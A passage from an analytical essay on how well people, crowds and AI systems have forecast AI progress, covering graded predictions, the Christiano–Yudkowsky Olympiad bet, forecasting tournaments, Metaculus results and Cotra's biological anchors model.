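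Over half the predictions were fully right, and the share fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024, as one would expect for more distant years. One of the correct predictions that most impressed the grader was that the largest training run in 2024 would use about 5 × 10²⁵ operations. The grader first checked this against a model trained on less than a tenth of that, but a commenter then pointed to Grok-2, which fits much better at 3 × 10²⁵. Kokotajlo wrongly predicted that chatbot hype would begin to fade in 2024, on the grounds that most people who enjoyed chatbots would already be using them, and that many new factories would ease the chip shortage. The grader thought he predicted technology better than society and underestimated what AI would be able to do.

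This is a much better record than most commentators can show, but many of the predictions depend on the same assumption, that language models would become large, expensive and commercially useful, so they don't amount to 35 separate tests. The essay attached no probabilities to its claims, so we can't tell from the grades whether Kokotajlo is well calibrated. There is also no good comparison. The grader cites the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov, who averaged 0.82 for correctness in an earlier study by the research group Arb, but Asimov was looking 36 years ahead on average. A more useful comparison would be how other people writing about AI in 2021 would have scored under the same rules.

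The scores also depend on who gives them. The grader changed several after showing them to Lifland, Kokotajlo's later co-author, who didn't review every item carefully and doesn't endorse all the results. The grader then had OpenAI's o3-mini model repeat the exercise for 2022 and 2023. Its correctness scores differed from the human ones by an average of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 2. Much of that gap may come from missing information, since the model had no web search and its training data stopped in October 2023. But the model also found two valid predictions that the grader had missed, so the list of predictions to grade was open to dispute too.

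The grades don't cover 2025 and 2026, the last two years in the essay. When asked in the comments what he would now change about those years, Kokotajlo said he would mainly put less emphasis on AI playing video games. His later work also shows how hard it is to correct for a forecaster's past errors. Someone who learned from the grading that Kokotajlo tends to be too cautious about capabilities might have moved his 2025 forecast for AGI earlier, but he has since moved it later by almost three years.

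### The Olympiad bet

A bet avoids some of these problems because two people fix the wording and their probabilities in advance. Christiano and Yudkowsky had long disagreed about how smoothly AI would progress. In November 2021 they found that their forecasts differed on whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest in which school students try to solve six very hard problems over two days.

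Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) describes a bet that Yudkowsky would win if an AI built before the contest earned a gold medal, under the usual time limits, at any International Mathematical Olympiad from 2022 to 2025. A silver or bronze medal would not count. Christiano put the probability of a gold medal at 8%. Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more, double the Metaculus figure at the time, and Christiano later treated the estimate as exactly 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at one of these contests, which he defined as problem 6 unless the mix of topics made problem 3 a better choice.

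Before the 2025 contest, Christiano added details in a comment on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a play-money prediction market about the bet. The AI had to exist by 15 July 2025 and spend no more than 4.5 hours on each day's problems. It could write its proofs in ordinary language, but would get no credit for a partly correct one. Christiano would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible. He also cleared up a disagreement about the deadline. Yudkowsky had at one point spoken of the capability existing by the end of 2025, which would have allowed attempts after the contest. Christiano said he would have given that version a 10% chance.

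That July, OpenAI and Google announced that experimental language models had solved the same five problems, but not problem 6. Each scored 35 points out of 42, just enough for gold. Willison (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, covers Google's result and notes that OpenAI had three former medallists grade its answers. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), OpenAI said its model had worked without tools or internet access and wasn't built specifically for the Olympiad. The market resolved in Yudkowsky's favour, and Christiano confirmed the result.

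Yudkowsky had given the event twice the probability that Christiano did, so the result favours him by 2 to 1. Christiano had called this "1 bit of epistemic credit", where a bit is one doubling of the odds. If a reader had trusted the two men equally, the result would raise Yudkowsky's share of that trust from 50% to 67%. If no AI had won gold, that outcome would have favoured Christiano by only 92 to 84, or about an eighth of a bit. He would have needed about eight such results to gain one bit.

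Even the factor of two is probably too large. Neither man had thought about the question for long, and when a commenter objected, Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable to update very little. Yudkowsky also thought the event unlikely. His Brier score on it is 0.71 and Christiano's is 0.85, both far worse than the 0.25 of someone who answered 50%.

Christiano's explanation of his error suggests that the bet measured his judgment of the Olympiad's difficulty rather than his understanding of AI. His first reaction had been that gold was significantly more than five years away. Within the week he raised his estimate of the odds, just by reading old Olympiad papers and finding that four solved problems are sometimes enough for gold. He thought he had made the common mistake of overrating the difficulty of tasks in a field he knew well, and that wanting to stay consistent had kept his final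 estimate too low. But he admitted that progress in AI mathematics had been close to the 90th percentile of what he expected.

He had imagined a fairly conventional theorem-proving program winning gold in a year when four problems sufficed. Language models won it instead, by solving five. That looks more impressive, but Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that those five happened to be no harder than problems AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than any AI had solved. With a different set of problems, the same models might have missed gold, and Christiano would have won.

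He had said in advance that a loss would change his forecasts more than his opinion of Yudkowsky. It might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a very sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%. But he said the bet tested an intuition about a field he had never worked in and had little bearing on whether AI progress follows trends, the subject they had been arguing about. The two had looked for better questions, including some on which Yudkowsky would be more confident, but found none that would resolve before AI had transformed the world. After the result, one commenter admitted losing track of which theories the bet was supposed to distinguish.

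### Records that nobody can score

The bet was a rare case of Yudkowsky putting a number on a near-term forecast. In *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (2022), the pseudonymous writer Jotto999 complained that Yudkowsky had nevertheless implied several times that his record was excellent. Yudkowsky had mocked Metaculus users for slowly moving towards conclusions he had reached six years earlier, but he had not published a forecast that could be compared with theirs. He had also claimed to have come out of a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson looking better than Hanson.

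Jotto999 compares this to a financial pundit who keeps warning of trouble, says nobody can predict when it will come, and takes credit each time the market falls. For a record to mean anything, a forecaster must publish predictions in advance, word them so that people will agree on whether they came true, and give probabilities. The forecaster must also make enough predictions to rule out luck and selective memory.

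Yudkowsky had said he avoided giving dates because he thought that naming years was bad for clear thinking, that his stated probabilities might be worse than his intuitions, and that timelines could harm people's mental health. He conceded that he acted like someone whose median fell well before 2050. Jotto999 answered that forecasters get better at stating probabilities with practice, and that an untested intuition could be wrong for years without its owner noticing. People who are well calibrated on three-year questions should have a better chance of forecasting AI thirty years ahead than people who aren't, though it may be that no one can do it.

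Yudkowsky's defenders replied in the comments that he had only said Metaculus was wrong about one exceptionally difficult question. A physicist might reasonably think the same about a question in physics without having forecast hundreds of other things. They also pointed out that he made his remark about 2050 publicly before the Metaculus estimate moved from 2052 to 2035, which they thought deserved a little credit even without a full distribution. They argued that most knowledge about AI comes from asking which theory best explains the past, and that it would be foolish to ignore this knowledge because nobody had registered it as a prediction.

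The defenders also made the fair complaint that some critics were inconsistent, saying that Yudkowsky had no record that could be scored and then citing his unscored mistakes as proof of a bad one. Jotto999 thought this was legitimate when the person had invited the comparison by claiming to have done well. Another reader agreed with the post's main argument but felt it focused too much on Yudkowsky, when hardly anyone who writes about AI has a proper forecasting record.

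That seems right, and it applies to Yudkowsky's opponents too. Christiano said that in discussions inside OpenAI he had given at least a 25% chance to language models scaling as well as they did with GPT-3, but that outsiders had no particular reason to be convinced by this. Yudkowsky had already told him that it was important to say such things in advance, where others could see them. A missing record isn't evidence of poor judgement. In the invented example, a commentator with no scorable predictions stays at 10%, and neither the commentator's confidence nor a critic's irritation should change that.

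### Garfinkel's case against deferring to Yudkowsky

A month after Jotto999's post, the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel reviewed Yudkowsky's past predictions. Yudkowsky had recently written that AI was almost certain to kill everyone, and Garfinkel worried that newcomers were adopting this view out of respect for Yudkowsky. In *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*, Garfinkel (2022) argues that newcomers should give Yudkowsky's estimates no more weight than those of any other intelligent person who has studied the subject at length.

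Two of Garfinkel's examples are predictions that clearly failed. In 1999, when Yudkowsky was about twenty, he guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and expected it to cause human extinction by default. In 2001 he thought that sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010, his own small team would build an AI that surpassed humans.

The third example is the 2008 debate with Hanson. Yudkowsky pictured a few programmers in a basement finding a deep insight and writing an AI that could rewrite itself, with little need for computing power. Hanson thought Yudkowsky was underrating computing power and data, both of which have since been central to progress. Garfinkel notes that Hanson was wrong too, in praising Cyc, a project far from modern machine learning that now looks like a dead end. Two further examples concern arguments about AI risk that Garfinkel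 thinks Yudkowsky treated as far stronger than they were. These examples count against Yudkowsky only if you accept Garfinkel's criticisms of the arguments, and Garfinkel later said he might drop one of the examples. Finally, Garfinkel complains that Yudkowsky has never publicly taken these mistakes into account.

Garfinkel admitted that he had cherry-picked the examples and that a fuller review would look better for Yudkowsky. This weakens his case considerably. The skilled commentators in the invented example are wrong half the time, so a critic could list five misses for a typical one who had made ten predictions. But in each of Garfinkel's examples, Yudkowsky was too confident of something dramatic. A bias like that is worth knowing about even without a full count, especially when the person's current forecast is also dramatic and confident.

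Some readers thought it unfair to bring up what Yudkowsky believed at twenty, and compared it to digging out someone's bad school essay. Garfinkel later replied that few young people decide a technology will soon kill everyone, then found an organisation and spend years trying to prevent it. He also thought the old belief was strikingly similar to the current one. But he agreed that he hadn't properly weighed Yudkowsky's mistakes against his long study of the subject and his part in developing the original arguments. He said he should have either defended his conclusion about deference more fully or offered the examples only as some evidence of Yudkowsky's reliability.

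The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo made a broader objection. He thought Yudkowsky was one of the best thinkers in the world on a very difficult topic, and that a mixed record is "the price of entry" for people who break new ground. Others have cleaner records mainly because they never made big claims. If readers judge people by their visible mistakes, they will favour those who say little or repeat the consensus over those who come up with ideas. Ngo also counted it strongly in Yudkowsky's favour that many people who once dismissed his concerns have since moved towards his position.

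Garfinkel replied that the first person to take a theory seriously isn't necessarily the best judge of whether it is true, and may have done so early because they were too confident before the evidence came in. Ngo accepted that Yudkowsky is overconfident, but thought readers should correct for it and still give his general outlook a lot of weight. He doubted that many decisions would change if Yudkowsky's probabilities were twice as high as they should be.

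Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, disagreed. He had heard second-hand that Yudkowsky put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99.99%. At that probability, work on preventing a catastrophic pandemic would matter in only one future out of 10,000, whereas at 50% it would matter in half of them. A funder choosing between the two causes needs to know whose estimate to trust. So does someone who wants an AI timeline, and for that purpose the dates Yudkowsky got wrong matter more than his originality.

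## Do AI specialists forecast better than skilled generalists, crowds and AI systems?

Some people who want an AI timeline would trust one forecast from a person who understands how AGI might be built over forecasts from any number of skilled generalists. Generalists know that projects usually run late and that most years are much like the one before, but they learned this in fields where the past is a fair guide. A specialist can tell which research results matter and which obstacles more money will remove. If most generalists can't, adding their opinions to the specialist's will make the forecast worse.

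Others trust people who have shown that they can forecast, because they think forecasting is a general skill that will carry over to AI. Superforecasters are used to checking how often similar things have happened before, and they have learned from many scored questions how sure they should be. They can also read what the specialists write. And unlike many specialists, they didn't come to AI because they already expected it to change the world.

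Both claims are about groups, so organisers can test them by giving specialists and generalists the same questions in advance and counting every miss.

### The Persuasion Tournament

Between June and October 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and domain experts (people with professional or scholarly expertise in the subject of a forecast) for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It rewarded them for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers, and the organisers could compare the groups. The results are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

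Overall, the groups were almost equally accurate. The most accurate group led the least accurate by 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the gap between the median participant and one at the 57th percentile, and luck could easily explain the difference. Both groups did far better than a sample of the educated public, whose average score was about that of a participant at the 3rd percentile.

The domain experts did have a clear lead on four AI outcomes. Three were language models' scores on the benchmarks MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (general knowledge) and QuALITY (understanding long texts). The fourth was the gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. All four results surprised both groups.

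| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave each outcome between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four outcomes were independent, multiplying those ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four depended largely on how fast language models would improve, so the evidence they provide together is much closer to that of a single outcome.

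On the Olympiad, the domain experts' 8.6% was close to Christiano's 8% and to the Metaculus figure at the time of his bet with Yudkowsky. People who followed AI, whether as researchers or hobbyists, seem to have mostly agreed, while the superforecasters were more sceptical. Knowing more about AI made the forecast better but still poor, since giving gold 8.6% results in a Brier score of 0.84.

The experts on climate technology also expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, but this made their forecasts less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among domain experts. Machines that take carbon dioxide directly out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and domain experts 0.60 million. Thirty-eight questions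 are too few to show whether the AI experts did better because they understood AI, or because specialists tend to be optimistic about progress in their own subject and AI happened to advance quickly.

Individual participants from either group failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. Both formulas did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. Suppose ten independent events each have a 5% chance. A forecaster who gives each of them 5% is exactly right, but there is a 60% chance that none occurs, in which case a formula that always gives 0% scores better. Many other questions were about quantities that change slowly. A person can beat the trend formula on these only by knowing when the trend will change, and within two or three years it usually doesn't. Yudkowsky had warned Shulman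 that people who extrapolate have many small successes before a large failure, and this tournament has so far allowed little time for such a failure.

When the institute took the median forecast on each question, accuracy rose by about one standard deviation, enough to move a participant from the middle of the field to about the 84th percentile. Taking the median cancels errors in opposite directions but not errors that nearly everyone shares, and nearly everyone underestimated AI. There was some evidence that the median forecasts beat the no-change formula, but none that they beat the trend.

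The institute had also hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose views on existential risk to believe. It sorted participants into quarters by accuracy and compared their estimates of various risks by 2100, but the correlations were all close to zero, so the better forecasters were not clearly more or less worried than the others. This makes sense if the short-run questions are unrelated to what people disagree about. Someone who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe this century at 1% and someone who puts it at 20% can agree on the price of hydrogen in 2024.

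### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The tournament's participants stopped forecasting in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which *Introducing LEAP* describes as a three-year survey. Every month or so, the institute sends new questions to AI scientists, people in industry, economists and policy researchers. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* corrects the institute's description of one early result, but the error doesn't affect the forecasts below.

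In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) attributed roughly half of the variation in expert forecasts to each person's own uncertainty and half to disagreement between people. When the two parts are equal, a forecast that pools everyone is about 1.4 times as wide as a typical individual's (the square root of two, since the variances add). A client who takes one expert's range at face value will therefore be too confident, even if the expert is well chosen. The researchers also found that the vast majority of the forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' claims about imminent superintelligence.

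These are the medians from the eighth survey, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2026:

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year of AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 | 2047 | – |
| Year AI completes eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Longest task AI completes 80% of the time by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |

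On this panel, the superforecasters expect both milestones slightly before the experts do, whereas in 2022 they were the more sceptical group. Their ratings of AI's importance have also risen more over the past year. The institute asks panelists to rate how important AI will be by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as the credit card, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among people who answered in both mid-2025 and spring 2026, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, and the public's only from 7.18 to 7.25.

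The superforecasters seem to have noticed that AI kept beating their expectations and adjusted. But the panel's experts also include economists and policy researchers, who may expect slower progress than AI researchers would, so some of the change since 2022 may come from who counts as an expert. The new order is also inconsistent, since in late 2025 the experts usually predicted more progress than the superforecasters on questions where the two groups differed.

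Few of the panel's forecasts have been tested. The clearest miss was on LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert expected the best score on the benchmark's hard problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed on 20 December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had a score of 33%, about five years earlier than forecast.

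This result is less bad for the experts than it sounds. A reader of the results pointed out that the 33% was five problems out of fifteen. When the institute asked its question, the top four models had each solved only one problem, and three different problems between them, so GPT-5.2 added only two to what AI could already solve. On a test this small, a forecaster can be right about the pace of progress and still be far off on the score.

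The forecasts of task length for 2026 have held up better so far. AI had managed tasks of 1.5 hours when the survey opened. METR's May result of 3 hours and 6 minutes already exceeded the public's median forecast for the end of the year, and AI still had more than seven months to pass the other two groups' forecasts. The institute says it looks forward to learning which panelists were most accurate and what they believe about other topics. That would be more useful than another comparison of group medians, which have been nearly the same on most questions.

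### Predicting 2025

The AI Digest invited its readers and followers to forecast how AI would progress during 2025, and Epoch AI analysed the answers of the 421 participants. Most were neither senior specialists nor proven forecasters. About 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected HLMI by 2030, and 90% by 2040, far earlier than the 2047 forecast by the researchers Grace and colleagues surveyed.

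Their median forecasts for five benchmarks were good, especially compared with those of 2022:

| Benchmark | Score when forecasting began | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems (human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software faults | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
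| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: extremely hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The FrontierMath forecast was partly luck, though. While people were answering, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10% too high among those who answered after it, so the combined forecast was almost exactly right. Those who answered later also had an easier task, because they knew about a large part of the year's progress.

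However, forecasters underestimated revenue. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. Forecasters started from a figure of $4.7 billion that was a few months out of date, but this explains only part of the error. Revenue at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion, and many forecasters expected it to double or triple in a year. Tripling the correct figure gives $19.2 billion, which is still more than a third too low. Continuing the trend, which had beaten many people in the Persuasion Tournament, would also have given too low a forecast here, because revenue grew nearly fivefold.

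About a third of the participants also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. On RE-Bench, 87% of the ranges contained it, so participants were slightly more cautious than necessary. On revenue, only 58% did. Although these participants expected more from AI than almost anyone else, they were too confident that its revenue would not grow unusually fast.

They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its own rating of the danger from AI help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons from "medium" to "high", which it did. Many had argued that models would struggle to invent new threats, and overlooked that a model could also reach "high" by giving useful help to someone with only basic training. Epoch AI mentions a separate study in which both superforecasters and biology experts drastically underestimated how much AI would help people with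 biology. The biologists knew their subject, but such a forecast also requires knowing how fast AI is improving, so it isn't obvious which specialists to ask when a question crosses two fields.

Two well-known forecasters, Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, took part in the AI Digest survey. Cotra, who wrote the biological anchors report, came third, and Wildeford, who regularly places near the top of forecasting contests, came fourteenth. Both have forecasting experience and follow AI closely. One contest with about a dozen related questions is too little evidence to tell whether Cotra's deeper knowledge put her ahead of Wildeford.

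Epoch AI found no clear link between people's timelines and their accuracy. On the benchmark questions, participants who expected HLMI by 2030 averaged −0.014 and those who expected it later averaged 0.059, in a contest where scores ran from about −6 to 2. A difference that small could easily be due to chance. The comparison also includes few real sceptics, since about four-fifths of the later group still expected HLMI by 2040.

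A forecaster can expect fast progress on benchmarks and still have a long timeline. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, has argued publicly that AGI is decades away. He and Lifland disagree less about next year's benchmark scores than about how much one can infer about AGI from them, so scoring their benchmark forecasts would not resolve their main disagreement.

### The crowd on Metaculus

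The crowd on Metaculus is larger and has a longer record on AI. In early 2023 some readers argued that its AI forecasts were barely better than chance. Metaculus replied with an analysis of 64 resolved yes-or-no questions about AI, on which 2,052 people had forecast. The median of those forecasts, weighted towards recent ones, had a Brier score of 0.207. A version that gave more weight to people with good records scored 0.182.

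Whether 0.207 is a good score depends on how hard the questions were. It is about the same as the 0.21 of the forecaster who gave 70% to each of ten events when seven of them occurred. When Metaculus ran a simulation that assumed its users' probabilities were exactly right, the score was still worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. The crowd may therefore have been well calibrated, but the score shows that it was often unsure, which may not be much help to a client who needs to act.

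The forecasts of quantities and dates were more informative. Metaculus scored 88 of them by treating each as a series of yes-or-no questions (will the figure be below 10, below 11, and so on) and averaging the Brier scores. The crowd averaged 0.096, whereas someone who spread probability evenly over the allowed range would have averaged 0.172. One reader noted the conflict of interest in a company grading its own product and asked for the data so that outsiders could repeat the work.

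Open Philanthropy (2023) reported weaker results from a tournament it had funded. Of 111 questions on AI progress, 69 had resolved by June 2023. Metaculus beat an even spread of probability on about 70% of them, but its average score was only 0.70, compared with 2.17 across all of the site's numerical questions (higher is better, and 0 is chance). The prize money hadn't helped, and forecasts weren't more accurate on questions that attracted more forecasters, perhaps because each question already had at least 25.

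Open Philanthropy also looked at an earlier, smaller set of questions that Metaculus gave to a mix of its top forecasters and AI safety experts. This group averaged 1.77 on the numerical questions. The result is consistent with a small group with both kinds of skill doing better than a crowd, but there were only eleven such questions, and they may have been easier.

The Metaculus crowd underestimated progress on benchmarks, as the Persuasion Tournament's participants had, and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. In the summer of 2023, these errors could have suggested that AI does well on tests but has little effect on the rest of the world. Two years later, the AI Digest's forecasters made nearly the opposite mistake. They were about right on benchmarks but far too low on revenue, so correcting for the 2023 errors would have made their forecasts worse.

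### AI systems as forecasters

A client can now also ask an AI system. In September 2026 an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The cup covers many kinds of events, and the systems read the news and reason about it much as people do. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) says he now thinks the best language models are close to the best people on social and political questions, though a year earlier he had written that they couldn't compete. He has been working with Preseen, a company that builds AI forecasting systems.

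A cup is a loose test, since entrants choose how many questions to answer. The spring 2026 cup had 1,130 human entrants, but only 54 forecast on more than three-quarters of the questions. Metaculus has a stricter comparison called FutureEval, in which ten of its best forecasters (the Pros) and the ten best AI systems answer the same questions without seeing each other's forecasts. The organisers combine each team's forecasts and compare the results. A score of 0 means a draw, and a negative score means the Pros won.

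In the second quarter of 2025 the AI team scored −20.03, the worst of its first four results. In spring 2026 Metaculus reported −1.25 on 99 shared questions, a gap too small to distinguish from luck. Wilson (2026) found in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the gap shrank again in the summer, to −0.26. The best individual forecasters were still human, with nine of the ten Pros beating every AI system in the spring and four doing so in the summer. Adding more AI systems to the team didn't help, as a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

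The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a test that compares AI systems with superforecasters. In July 2026 it announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the gap had probably closed. The LEAP panel had expected this to take longer. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) reports that the median superforecaster on the panel thought AI would beat the superforecasters' score by 2028, and the median expert by 2030. Those forecasts could still prove right, because AI has probably only matched that score so far. But in October 2025 the institute had extended a straight line through past scores and projected parity in November 2026, only four months after the date of the announcement.

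Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts and so has an interest in the outcome, but the main objection in its *Not So Fast* is sound. The superforecasters answered their questions once, in 2024. AI systems have answered different questions since then, so the institute can compare the two only by estimating how hard each set of questions was. Many superforecasters on the panel made the same objection. They added that the questions lean towards finance, weather and sport, where quick access to data matters more than judgement, and that with new systems entering every two weeks, one was bound to pass the mark by chance eventually.

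About half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and entrants see the current price. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) checked how many of the 527 entrants up to August had beaten that price. Of those with enough resolved questions to test, 442 did worse than the price, and none clearly beat it once Dominus allowed for the number of entrants. The superforecasters' median came close, as did one AI system. Anyone who copied the price would have finished ahead of nearly every entrant, so a high score on these questions is weak evidence of independent insight.

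Some earlier claims of parity were weaker still, because researchers had tested their systems on events that had already happened. The outcome may have been in a model's training data, or the model may find it in a search. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's own tests and other research, describes one system that narrowly beat the human crowd on 177 old questions, with a Brier score of 0.0934 against 0.0952 (lower is better). Another researcher couldn't reproduce this on different questions. Leaderboards can also reward gambling. As *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) explains, a system that assumed one candidate would win the 2024 US election, and answered every political question for 2025 accordingly, had a 50% chance of doing extremely well. A well-calibrated system would have had less chance of coming top. Similarly, a person who bases every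 forecast on one view of AI will look exceptionally skilled if that view is right.

Even with these reservations, AI systems are now about as accurate as the best people on ordinary short-range questions, and they cost far less. A team of superforecasters may charge thousands of dollars and take weeks, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. An AI system could go through fifty questions about next year's chips, benchmarks and revenue every morning. Nobody has yet shown that AI systems can forecast when AGI will arrive. Many questions about timelines are conditional, such as when AGI will arrive if companies stop increasing their spending on computing power. Around the end of 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions. Experts told Astral Codex Ten that the systems had since improved but were probably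 still behind top superforecasters.

### From short questions to long ones

Nearly all of this evidence comes from questions that resolved within about three years, and for AI systems mostly within months. Skill may last longer than that, since Open Philanthropy found that Metaculus did no worse on questions about two years from resolution than on those less than a year away. A 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues found that superforecasters could tell what would and wouldn't happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. But even the superforecasters got worse with distance, and the LEAP experts' median date for AGI is about 24 years away, nearly thirty times as far as 300 days.

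Testing forecasts at that range takes decades. Philip Tetlock, the institute's chief scientist, collected long-range forecasts about world politics in 1988 and more in 1997. He, Karvetski and colleagues analysed them in 2022 and 2023 in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. The forecasts were about things that change slowly, unlike AI, so even a good result would be only a rough guide to forecasts of AGI.

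Lifland and Erdil disagree about what AI will still lack once it has passed the benchmarks, and this may be a bigger difficulty than how far ahead the forecasts look. Practice at short-term questions doesn't settle it. Knowledge of AI may help, but people who know a great deal about it, including these two, have reached very different answers.

Short-run records are still useful for ruling people out. Someone who is regularly surprised by next year's AI, or whose 95% predictions come true 60% of the time, is unlikely to be more reliable about 2045. In the Persuasion Tournament, short-run accuracy separated participants from the public by a wide margin. Among people who pass such a test, though, a slightly better score is little reason to prefer one over another. A client would learn more by asking each of them what they expect to see in the next two years that someone with a different timeline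 would not.

The tournament included one question of this kind, on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% probability, and the domain experts, only five of whom answered, gave it 9%. If he does affirm it, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91.

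## What does expert judgement add to a public model?

An expert's good record on short-term questions offers little support for a forecast decades away, so a client may prefer to inspect the reasoning behind the forecast, which a public model makes possible. Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors report has been public since 2020, so people have had time to compare several of its assumptions with events.

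Cotra wrote *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) for Open Philanthropy, which was deciding how much to spend on AI risk. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022), the foundation had $20 billion, probably the majority of the money in the field. In the report, Cotra released the calculation as a Python program and linked to a platform where readers could see what values other people would choose. She warned that there might be errors, and asked readers not to spread the main graphs on social media because the conclusions weren't the foundation's official view.

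### From the human brain to a date

The report estimates when a developer could first afford to train a "transformative" model. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Cotra defined transformative AI as software that would make the economy grow ten times as fast, doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25. She thought a model slightly less capable than a person might be enough if companies ran many copies of it.

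The calculation starts with an estimate by Cotra's colleague Joe Carlsmith that a computer would need about 10¹⁵ operations per second to match the brain, roughly one per second for each synapse (a connection between neurons). Cotra divided this by ten because a transformative model needn't do everything a person can. She then multiplied the result by about a hundred because engineers' designs usually start out worse than evolution's. For example, an eye is still sharper and smaller than a camera, and takes fewer resources to make.

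Even with a computer as powerful as the brain, somebody has to find the program that makes it intelligent, and Cotra thought Kurzweil and other early futurists had underestimated what that would cost. She made six guesses, or anchors, about how much computation this search would take. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* (2022) summarises them:

| Anchor | What the computation has to match | Median number of operations | Weight |
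|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain growing up, from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Training a brain-sized network on tasks of up to 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | Training a network with the brain's processing power, but only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, on tasks that take years | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Training a brain-sized network on tasks of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
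| Neural network, long horizon | Training a brain-sized network on tasks of 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All the nervous systems in our ancestry since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The horizon is the amount of experience a model needs before anyone can tell whether a change has made it better. For a model that guesses the next word, a second's worth of text may be enough. Cotra considered the horizon the largest uncertainty in her forecasting model. She gave the remaining 10% of the weight to the possibility that all six anchors were much too low. Her estimates of the computation needed spanned about 22 orders of magnitude.

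The remaining steps turn computation into a date. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years, and that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years. She expected spending on the largest training run to double every two years after 2025, until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. For each year, the model gives the probability that a developer can afford a large enough training run. This probability was about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100, with a median of 2052. Cotra rounded the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

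A hand calculation roughly reproduces this median. Effective compute is the computation used to train a model, multiplied by the efficiency gain from better algorithms. If algorithms also halve the computation needed every two and a half years, the three trends together make effective compute grow nearly 2.5 times a year. GPT-3 took about 10²³ operations to train in 2020, and the middle anchors are about twelve orders of magnitude higher. At the growth rate above, effective compute reaches them in about 31 years, or around 2051.

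### Where judgement entered

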